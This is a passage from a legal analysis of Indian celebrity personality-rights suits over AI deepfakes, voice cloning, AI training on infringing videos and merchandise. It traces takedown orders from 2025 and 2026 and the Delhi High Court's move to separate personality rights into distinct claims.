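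Google's objection changed one part of the order. Johar had complained about GIFs on Tenor, a Google service. Google's lawyer replied that Johar already had a contract with Tenor, so a blanket ban would conflict with his own licence. Arora instead decided that Johar would identify the GIFs he objected to and Google would act within 72 hours, after checking them against the contract.

No one appeared for the AI sites. Arora ordered the registrars to suspend the domains of covers.ai, which offered an AI voice swap using Johar's voice, and of a site with a "Karan Johar AI chatbot". Suspending a domain takes down everything on it, including material unrelated to the plaintiff. When the actor Salman Khan sued in December, his list also included covers.ai, for offering Khan's voice, so the earlier suspension may not have worked.

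Arora allowed Johar to ask Google, Meta, X and Pinterest to remove "any mirror or identical content" he found in future, but she set no deadline for them to respond.

### Asha Bhosle and later reports to YouTube

Within weeks the Bombay High Court went further on voice cloning, in a suit by the playback singer Asha Bhosle. Bar and Bench's *Bombay High Court protects Asha Bhosle's personality rights against AI misuse* reports that she sued Mayk Inc, an AI company that allegedly offered clones of her voice, along with Amazon, Flipkart, Google and an artist selling clothes with her picture. Justice Arif Doctor followed the order in Arijit Singh's case on the liability of companies that offer voice-cloning tools. He also counted it in her favour that some defendants had received notice but did not appear.

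Doctor barred the AI platforms and the seller from using her voice, "vocal style" and manner of singing without written consent. They had to remove the infringing material and hand over copies for destruction. Bar and Bench lists cloned recordings, merchandise and digital content as infringing material, but does not mention the voice models. A company that kept its model could make the recordings again, though this would breach the injunction. Doctor also included caricatures among the things a celebrity can prima facie control, which is hard to reconcile with *DM Entertainment*.

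Google had to take down the listed YouTube links and then remove similar AI-generated content whenever someone reported it. Removing similar content requires much more of YouTube than removing identical copies. Software can match a copy of a known video, but someone has to decide whether a new song in a Bhosle-like voice is close enough to the old one, or uses AI at all. Under *Shreya Singhal*, platforms had not had to make this kind of judgment. Amazon and Flipkart took on a comparable duty for new listings.

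| Plaintiff | Time to remove listed links | Account details | Copies found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aishwarya Rai Bachchan | 72 hours | Filed with the court within 7 days | No provision |
| Abhishek Bachchan | 72 hours | Filed with the court within 7 days | No provision |
| Karan Johar | One week for most links | Platforms to provide them, no separate deadline | Johar may report identical content |
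| Asha Bhosle | One week for Amazon and Flipkart | Given to Bhosle, including payment details | Platforms to remove similar content when notified |

Other singers also sued. In October, Kumar Sanu brought *Kumar Sanu Bhattacharjee v. Jammable Limited & Ors* (2025) in the Delhi High Court against the voice-conversion site that had featured in Singh's complaint.

### The Bachchans' claim over AI training

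Besides the removal of videos, the Bachchans sought a permanent injunction and $450,000 (about 4 crore rupees) from Google and others. Their filings ran to 1,500 pages and mostly concerned little-known sellers of merchandise, according to the Reuters report carried by GDN Online. The couple also objected to a YouTube policy that lets creators allow other companies to train AI models on their videos. Semafor's *Bollywood actors raise legal concerns with YouTube's AI training policy* describes the couple's request for safeguards to keep videos that violated their rights out of such training.

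The Bachchans argued that a deepfake does harm when people watch it and again when an AI model is trained on it. Firstpost's *Aishwarya Rai Bachchan and Abhishek Bachchan file lawsuit against YouTube* quotes them as saying that such training could "multiply the instances of use of any infringing content". Pravin Anand, a lawyer for both Bachchans, expanded on this argument in November while representing Ajay Devgn. He told the court that AI systems trained on explicit or misleading videos might attribute the acts shown in them to the actor, and that YouTube also let uploaders earn money from the same videos.

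Taking down a video does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Safe harbour is also a less obvious defence because the claim concerns Google's own policy, although the creator still chooses whether to permit the training.

The couple's argument is weakest on causation. A model can learn Aishwarya Rai Bachchan's face from her films and interviews, which would stay in its training data even if every deepfake were removed. The safeguards might reduce false claims about her, but they would do little to stop people from making new deepfakes. The couple would also have to show that a company had trained a model on one of the disputed videos.

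Karia's September orders contain no direction on training. He gave the defendants four weeks after service to reply and listed both cases for 15 January 2026. It is unclear how Google has answered the training argument or whether the court has taken it up since. In Devgn's suit, Google's lawyer said only that the company would obey the court's directions, and asked that uploaders be told to remove their videos first. Arora barred Google and other parties from violating Devgn's rights but did not rule on the training policy.

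### Complaining to the platform first

In Devgn's case, several Facebook pages had posted AI images of him with actresses. Some of the images were obscene, and some had been up since June. Arora pointed out on 27 November that he could have reported them under the IT Rules, which then required the platform's grievance officer to act within 24 hours. This would have been cheaper and quicker than suing, and in her experience the platforms did not oppose removing such content. She warned that anyone who sued in future without first using the complaint process might not get an ex parte injunction, and said lawyers had a duty to tell their clients this.

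Devgn still got an order. At Google's and Meta's request, Arora ordered the identified uploaders to take down their posts first, and the platforms to remove them if the uploaders didn't. If Devgn later found an identical copy, the platforms had 48 hours to act on his request or tell him why they objected, which was a firmer arrangement than Johar's. Arora let a fan page keep up some posts that were neither commercial nor obscene until she could hear from the page. "You have to give some leeway to fan pages," she told him, according to Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court directs takedown of Ajay Devgan's obscene deepfakes*.

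She applied the warning leniently to the Telugu film star N.T. Rama Rao Jr, known as Jr NTR, who came before her on 8 December. She told the platforms to treat his plaint, the document that begins a suit, as a complaint under the IT Rules. The Delhi High Court's *Nandamuri Taraka Rama Rao v. Ashok Kumar / John Doe and Ors* (2025) records that by 22 December the social media companies had responded, he wanted nothing more from them on the original links, and he was dropping six other defendants from the suit. When he produced a further list of social media links, Arora handled it the same way. The injunction she granted that day dealt with merchandise.

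Salman Khan's lawyer admitted on 11 December that his client had not complained to the platforms either, and asked for the same treatment. In the Delhi High Court's *Salman Khan vs Ashok Kumar/John Doe & Ors* (2025), Arora gave X, Meta, Google and Telegram three days to decide on the links he had listed. If they had reservations, they had to send him their reasons, and she would settle the dispute at the next hearing. The chance to object mattered because Khan's list included an Instagram account that he said could influence a legal case involving him, which has little to do with control over his identity. Under the September orders, a platform had to remove such a link once it was on the judge's list.

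Arora issued direct orders only to the other defendants. Sellers and GIF sites had 72 hours to remove Khan's material, and registrars had to suspend the domains of several AI image, chatbot and voice sites. She also let anyone affected who was not primarily an infringer ask her to modify the injunction if they promised not to infringe Khan's rights.

One judge issued all these directions, and she did not turn away any of these plaintiffs for skipping the complaint. Complaining first also brought no obvious advantage. Pawan Kalyan, an actor and deputy chief minister of Andhra Pradesh, had complained before his hearing on 12 December, and CDJ Legal News' *Delhi HC directs social media platforms to act* (2025) reports that the platforms got seven days to act, compared with three in Khan's case.

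The new practice is an improvement for celebrities who mainly want a deepfake taken offline. They do not have to prove to a judge that they are celebrities, and they may not need to sue at all. They still need a court if they want to identify or restrain the uploader. Platforms can now object before removing anything, but they have to make the first decision themselves. Uploaders gained much less, because the platform and the celebrity's lawyers can decide between them whether a link stays up, and neither has much reason to argue that an uploader's joke was lawful.

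The complaint process also fits deepfakes better than merchandise, since a poster with a genuine photograph of Jr NTR is neither an impersonation nor a morphed image. Amazon and three other shopping platforms told Arora that they could not act on his complaints about trade marks, copyright or his likeness without a court order, which is close to what *Shreya Singhal* had held. She replied that they could not take a "hands-off approach" once someone had specifically complained. She called Amazon's position inconsistent because it had removed listings on a complaint in another suit before her that same day. She ordered all four platforms to file their policies for handling such complaints, but did not hold that any of them had lost safe harbour.

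Direct orders continued in 2026, increasingly requiring uploaders to act first. On 30 July the court returned to Khan's suit to address a teaser for the film *Kala Hiran*. SCC Online's *Delhi High Court orders takedown of "Kala Hiran" teaser* (2026) reports that the uploaders had 24 hours to remove it. If they did not, X, Meta and Google had to act within 24 hours of hearing from Khan.

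## 2026: the Delhi High Court narrows the claim

In early 2026, plaintiffs kept winning orders like those of 2025. In February the Delhi High Court granted the singer Jubin Nautiyal an ex parte injunction in a suit over AI platforms and online marketplaces, according to Sourav's *Delhi HC Grants Jubin Nautiyal Ex Parte Injunction Against AI Platforms* (2026). The first defendant was Jammable, a voice-conversion site that had also featured in Arijit Singh's and Kumar Sanu's suits. The court also stopped the release of *AI Love Story*, an AI-generated film that used the Telugu actor Akira Nandan's name and likeness without his consent, according to King Stubb & Kasiva's *Delhi High Court Grants Interim Injunction Against AI-Generated Movie* (2026). In March, Justice Jyoti Singh ruled for the actress Sonakshi Sinha against Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbots. Maheshwari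 & Co's *Delhi High Court Reinforces Celebrity Rights in AI Misuse* calls the decision a strong stand. The businessman Sanjiv Goenka and the actor Allu Arjun won interim orders in April.

Some judges already had doubts about how much the claim covered. In November 2025, in a suit by the podcaster Raj Shamani, the Delhi High Court found that hearing his complaint about parody videos with his other claims "would embarrass the trial" because they involved different defences. In spring 2026, Justice Tushar Rao Gedela, who had granted Nautiyal's injunction, heard a dispute between two online tutoring companies, partly over the use of the identity of the student who had come top in the national law school entrance test. He warned that extending the right to every academic success would lead to "absurdity and incongruity", according to IANS's *Delhi High Court cautions against over-expansive interpretation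 of personality rights*.

SpicyIP's *AIR-1, Right of Publicity-0* (2026) replied that the real absurdity was that courts still treated personality rights as a single cause of action, meaning one legal wrong with one set of facts to prove, when the term covers several. By November, a Delhi High Court judge had reached much the same view.

### Abhishek Sharma's suit and the line with defamation

Abhishek Sharma, a cricketer who had topped the international T20 rankings, sued over AI images, false rumours and merchandise. At a hearing on 7 July, his lawyer told Singh that one post had used AI to alter a real photograph of Sharma with his manager and create a false impression. Meta's lawyer thought it looked like an ordinary paparazzi picture. He argued that false or unsavoury statements fall under defamation or privacy law. He also said that Sharma's list had grown from about 25 links to about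 4,000, and that platforms would in effect have to "clean up the internet" of anything critical of Sharma. Singh saw "a thin line between defamation and personality rights" and said the matter was "in a flux", according to ANI's *Delhi HC Examines Personality Rights in Abhishek Sharma's AI Image Case* (2026).

Whether a claim is labelled defamation or breach of personality rights affects what each side has to prove. A person sued for defamation can argue that the statement was true or fair comment, and the Supreme Court repeated in *Bloomberg* that judges should rarely restrain publication before trial in such cases. In personality rights suits, judges have mostly asked whether the plaintiff consented. A celebrity can therefore avoid the defences to defamation by challenging a damaging but true post as a breach of personality rights.

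Two days later Singh said she would restrain the defendants "as we usually do", Srivastava reports in *Delhi High Court issues summons in Abhishek Sharma's personality rights suit*. Her order, the Delhi High Court's *Abhishek Sharma versus Ashok Kumar & Ors* (2026), states that no third party has a right to use Sharma's attributes without his consent. It barred seven Facebook and Instagram accounts and unknown defendants from exploiting his persona for commercial or personal gain, and from publishing "any photographs" featuring him or any "false or obscene content" about him. Read literally, the ban on photographs would stop a cricket page with more than a million followers from posting a genuine picture of Sharma batting. The ban on false content has the effect of a defamation injunction, though the order does not apply the law of defamation.

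The annex listed sixteen links for takedown, far fewer than Meta had feared. Several posts had already gone. Two of the links were to Instagram posts and fourteen were to listings for shirts, posters and photo frames, including a T-shirt whose web address contains a different cricketer's name. Singh allowed 36 hours for removal, although since February the IT Rules had given platforms only three hours to comply with a court order.

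### Alakh Pandey: a limit written into the injunction

Alakh Pandey, the founder of the tutoring company Physics Wallah, asked for an order covering every aspect of his persona in every medium, including indexing. The legal academic Aakanksha Kumar (2026), in *[Part I] The Road Not Taken (Down)*, describes this as the template for recent celebrity suits, whatever their facts. On 4 August, Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani told Pandey's lawyers to sort their complaints, defendant by defendant, into commercial uses of his persona and sexually vulgar content that went beyond satire or parody. He said libel fell outside the claim.

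The next day Bhambhani granted an ex parte injunction that covered only sexually vulgar portrayals of Pandey, unlicensed monetisation of his personality, and impersonation. He wrote that the concept of personality rights "may be over broad and therefore susceptible to misapplication", as Thapliyal (2026) reports in *Personality Rights Can't Extinguish Caricature, Lampooning Or Parody*. He wanted to stop plaintiffs from using it to suppress information about wrongdoing, or to extinguish caricature and parody that did not commercially exploit them. He relied on *DM Entertainment*, which Justice Arora had used in 2025 to leave up eight of the links in Karan Johar's case. Bhambhani went further by writing the limit into the injunction itself.

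The order leaves unclear whether satirists can earn money from their parodies. A YouTuber who runs advertisements on a parody of Pandey is also monetising Pandey's personality without a licence. The order protects parody only so far as it "may not amount to commercial exploitation", so the YouTuber's protection depends on whether advertising income counts as exploitation. In Jackie Shroff's case, Justice Narula had treated such income as a reason to leave a video up.

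Bhambhani was also more careful about copies than the Bombay High Court had been in Asha Bhosle's case, where Google had to remove "similar" content on request. If Pandey finds a mirror of a website the order covers, he must send the evidence on affidavit to the internet provider or domain registrar. The recipient only has to verify, as a technical matter, that the site is a mirror, and then block it. Bhambhani reasoned that an intermediary must stay strictly neutral to keep safe harbour, so a court should not ask it to decide whether content is lawful. He saw no real risk of misuse, since Pandey was unlikely to ask for a site he had licensed to be blocked. A more likely misuse is a request to block a critic's site, but the technical check should catch that too, unless the site is a copy.

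The court gave less protection to the uploaders' anonymity. Srivastava reports in *Personality rights cannot be used to stifle freedom of expression, satire* that Google, Telegram, X and Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, had to disclose the basic subscriber details of the people behind the flagged sites.

### Two sisters, two judges

On 11 August, Bhambhani refused to make a blanket order against the 6,884 links listed by the actress Janhvi Kapoor. Her complaint covered AI-generated pornography, impersonation, fake booking agencies and chatbots. He told her lawyers to separate the links into three groups: pornographic or sexually vulgar content, content that directly made money from her personality, and content that used her name and likeness to promote goods and services. Only the first group, which contained 552 links, or 8 percent of the total, came down at once.

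Kumar points out that the other two groups need different evidence. For direct monetisation, Kapoor has to show that someone took commercial advantage of her identity. For the promotion of goods, she may also have to show passing off, meaning that buyers would think she was connected with the goods. Srivastava reports in *Delhi HC appoints advocate Gautam Bhatia as amicus curiae* that Bhambhani declined to remove fan pages wholesale because of the effect on free speech, and asked the lawyers to help him bring "some sanity" to the concept.

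The same court treated her sister Khushi Kapoor, also an actress, quite differently, though she had the same lawyers. Khushi's suit was before Singh on the same day, but nobody appeared for her when the court called the case a second time. The lawyers returned the next morning and pressed for the removal of about 170 links. Kumar suspects they had learned something from Bhambhani's hearing about how many links to include. Singh granted a broad injunction against using Khushi's name, image, likeness and persona, including in AI-generated content, and ordered specified links taken down within 36 hours.

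Singh's order also covered a Facebook page called "Khushi Kapoor" with 567,000 followers. Khushi's lawyers argued that the page's size, about 28 percent of her own Instagram following, showed that it had deceived a substantial part of the public. In *[Part III] The Road Not Taken (Down)* (2026), Kumar answers that a follower count measures interest in a person, not a belief about who runs the page. The page described itself as offering updates about Khushi, and its last post was from 2023. Kumar's objection seems right. Singh's reported reasoning establishes that the public recognises Khushi, but passing off also requires a misrepresentation and resulting damage. A publicity claim does not require misrepresentation, but it does require a commercial benefit to the defendant, which the reasoning does not identify.

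On 13 August, Bhambhani took up a 2023 suit by Aaradhya Bachchan, the daughter of Abhishek and Aishwarya, and granted nothing. He asked three questions instead:

- Can a family name acquire a reputation and qualify as intellectual property?
- Does fake news about a person violate any intellectual property right?
- Can injury to reputation count as a violation of intellectual property rights?

Kumar (2026), in *[Part II] The Road Not Taken (Down)*, mostly answers no. She argues that "Bachchan" has become a word for a type of hero as well as a family's name. In the 2024 film *Jigra*, a woman about to rescue her brother from a foreign prison says that she will now have to become Bachchan, which the English subtitles translate as "it's time to play the hero". A family monopoly over such a word would restrict ordinary speech. She would leave fake news to defamation, privacy, malicious falsehood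 and the criminal law on impersonation, unless it also trades commercially on the person's identity.

These questions also affect where a celebrity can sue and how quickly. Kumar writes that lawyers frame these suits as intellectual property disputes and value them just above the threshold for filing in the Delhi High Court. The suits then go to the court's commercial judges, and plaintiffs can skip mediation by pleading urgency. Sharma's July order, for example, begins by excusing him from mediation and from giving the government notice before suing. If injury to reputation is not an intellectual property matter, a plaintiff with no other complaint loses these advantages. On 1 July another judge of the court had already confined the politician Raghav Chadha's suit to defamation.

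### The free speech objection

Because hardly anyone was arguing the other side, Bhambhani appointed an amicus curiae, a lawyer who assists the court without representing a party, in each of two suits. Rohan Alva was appointed in the actor Vivek Oberoi's suit, apparently by mid-August, and Gautam Bhatia in Janhvi Kapoor's on 3 September. Both are constitutional lawyers.

Oberoi's lawyer withdrew for lack of instructions. According to Kumar, nobody appeared for Oberoi even after the court had appointed Alva, yet the original, untested injunction stayed in force. She describes law built from such orders as "merely unopposed" rather than settled.

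In October, Bhatia told Bhambhani that the law does not recognise a standalone claim for personality rights combined with a broad John Doe injunction. Thapliyal (2026), in *Broad 'Personality Rights' Claims Risk Free Speech*, reports that Bhatia also asked for satire, memes and fan works to be protected.

The two halves of his objection reinforce each other. Each defence belongs to a particular wrong, as truth does to defamation, so a claim with no defined wrong has no defined defences. A John Doe order then applies the undefined claim to people who are not in court to object. Someone planning a meme cannot tell whether an order against "exploiting" a star's persona covers it. The claim also raises a constitutional difficulty, because the grounds for restricting speech in Article 19(2) include defamation and decency but not control over one's identity.

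The clearest case for the broader claim is in Singh's order for Khushi Kapoor. She considered it settled that a person with established personality rights can obtain an injunction against unauthorised use. In her view, such use causes commercial harm and also affects privacy and the right to live with dignity. Plaintiffs can also cite the aside in *Rajagopal* about "non-advertising" uses, though read literally it would make most biographies unlawful.

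Plaintiffs have a better practical argument, which is that without John Doe orders, the victim of a deepfake could do little about anonymous uploaders. Bhambhani himself granted quick relief against obscene content. This justifies orders against unknown people who do something clearly unlawful, such as posting fake pornography, but not orders that bind everyone who uses a famous name. Bhatia's objection is therefore much stronger against the breadth of these orders than against the use of John Doe orders at all.

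### Justice Kaurav separates the claims

Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav turned these doubts into rulings. He held that personality rights are not a single cause of action and that the mere use of someone's identity is not unlawful, as Thapliyal (2026) reported on 4 November in *Personality Rights Not A Single Cause Of Action*. In July, Singh had found nearly the opposite, that nobody had a right to use Sharma's attributes without his consent. Both judges sat alone, so only a larger bench or the Supreme Court could settle the disagreement.

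Kaurav then decided Sharma's suit on 23 November in the Delhi High Court's *Abhishek Sharma vs Ashok Kumar & Ors* (2026). He refused to let a plaintiff combine different claims under personality rights to obtain one all-embracing injunction, according to Akila News' Gujarati report. He found five kinds of grievance in the suit: reputation, privacy, dignity, commercial value and publicity. He said harm to reputation ordinarily falls under defamation law. The table below sorts the other four by Kumar's classification, with examples from Singh's July order.

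| Interest | Example from Sharma's suit | Closest legal claim | What he would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | A video spreading false rumours, with over 270,000 views | Defamation | A statement that damaged his reputation, subject to defences such as truth |
| Privacy | AI images suggesting an intimate relationship with a team's chief executive | Breach of privacy | An intrusion into his private life, or use of his likeness without consent |
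| Dignity | Obscene AI images | Breach of privacy or malicious falsehood | A degrading or knowingly false depiction |
| Commercial value | Jerseys that seem to carry his endorsement | Passing off | Goodwill, a misrepresentation and damage |
| Publicity | Posters that sell because he is on them | Publicity right | Commercial use of his identity, with no need for confusion |

The rows can overlap. One AI image of Sharma with the chief executive could be defamatory, invade his privacy and earn advertising money for the page. He could still bring all three claims, but separating them means that he must prove each one and that the page's operator can raise the defence that fits each.

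Kaurav's approach also reduces the importance of fame. Singh's July order described Sharma's career in four paragraphs, including his 135 runs in one innings and his 10.4 million Instagram followers. In Bombay, Justice Chagla's test in Arijit Singh's case had first required the plaintiff to be a celebrity. Kaurav said that fame does not by itself decide whether someone can sue, but that it matters to the commercial value of the person's identity and to the harm or compensation that may follow from misuse. An unknown woman whose face appears in fake pornography has suffered the same wrong as a film star, even if her identity has no commercial value.

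Kaurav's approach also gives a better answer to Gedela's case about the exam topper. The judge there asked whether her achievement was great enough to earn personality rights. Under Kaurav's approach, the court would ask whether the tutoring company had misled students or profited from her identity, and the size of her achievement would mainly affect how much money she was awarded.

### The fandom defence

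Merchandise is the hardest of the five to classify. Kaurav discussed the "fandom defence", the argument that a fan who buys a picture or T-shirt does not always assume endorsement or a business connection. Kumar had used the term in *Part II: Flower Nahi, Fire*, an April post on Allu Arjun's order. She drew on the English case in which Rihanna successfully sued over a T-shirt bearing her picture. The court recognised no general right in a person's image and ruled for Rihanna only because the facts were unusual.

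If a seller can prove it, the defence defeats a passing-off claim, because nobody has been misled. It may not defeat a publicity claim, because under *Titan* a celebrity need not prove confusion. Against publicity claims, Kumar argues in her September posts that the right should protect the value a star lends to another product, as when Sharma endorses Colgate. On a poster, the star's image is the product, so it lends no value to anything else. She adds that cheap unofficial merchandise lets poorer fans take part in a celebrity culture they helped to create.

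The first part of this argument is persuasive for a poster but less so for a jersey, which people would buy without a name on it. The argument also gives little weight to licensing. If anyone may print Sharma's face on a mug, a company has less reason to pay him for permission, even if no buyer is confused. Whether the law should protect that income is a policy choice, which Kaurav did not settle for every future seller.

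Kaurav nevertheless made Singh's interim order permanent. Sharma's lawyer had told him that the disputed material had been taken down, so there was little left to try. Kaurav said that disposing of the suit this way did not finally decide all the underlying questions, and that the order imposed no blanket ban on news, criticism, satire, parody or fan expression. This limit counters the most restrictive reading of Singh's ban on photographs.

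Singh had barred the four merchandise sellers in the suit from selling anything with Sharma's name or image. That restraint is now permanent, even though Kaurav treated the fandom defence as a serious argument. Other sellers of similar posters can still raise that defence.

Sharma may take new material covered by the order directly to the social media companies and online sellers, much as Justice Arora had encouraged plaintiffs to do in 2025. Platforms will then have to decide for themselves whether a post is a forbidden AI image or permitted satire.

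### Relief the court still grants

Kaurav has kept granting relief while narrowing the theory behind it. He gave the actress Kriti Sanon an interim order that protects her name, image, likeness and voice and requires the removal of content she had flagged, Srivastava reports in *Delhi High Court protects personality rights of Kriti Sanon*. In October he granted the actor Arjun Kapoor a decree against the commercial exploitation of his name, image and likeness, and ordered infringing links taken down, according to Thapliyal (2026) in *Delhi High Court Decrees Arjun Kapoor's Personality Rights Suit*. Kapoor's suit was still before Gedela on 29 April, so the final order came within six months of that date.

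Thapliyal (2026), in *Delhi High Court Decrees Amitabh Bachchan's Personality Rights Suit Against Multiple Defendants*, reported on 6 November that Kaurav had restrained several defendants from unauthorised commercial use of Bachchan's name, image and voice. Bachchan had waited almost four years for the decree. It is consistent with the ruling reported two days earlier, because even Kumar accepts the part of the claim that covers commercial use. Under the new approach, celebrities who mainly object to rude remarks about them have the most to lose, while plaintiffs complaining of a fake endorsement or a pirated voice lose little.

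New plaintiffs continue to sue, including the actor Manoj Bajpayee and the educator Vikas Divyakirti, whose suits both came before Kaurav in September. The Supreme Court may also have to consider the subject, because Amit Jani, the producer of *Kala Hiran*, has challenged the interim order that took down his film's teaser at Salman Khan's request. Kumar listed the case as pending on 8 September, and regards it as the first time anyone has asked the Supreme Court to rule directly on a personality rights dispute of this kind.
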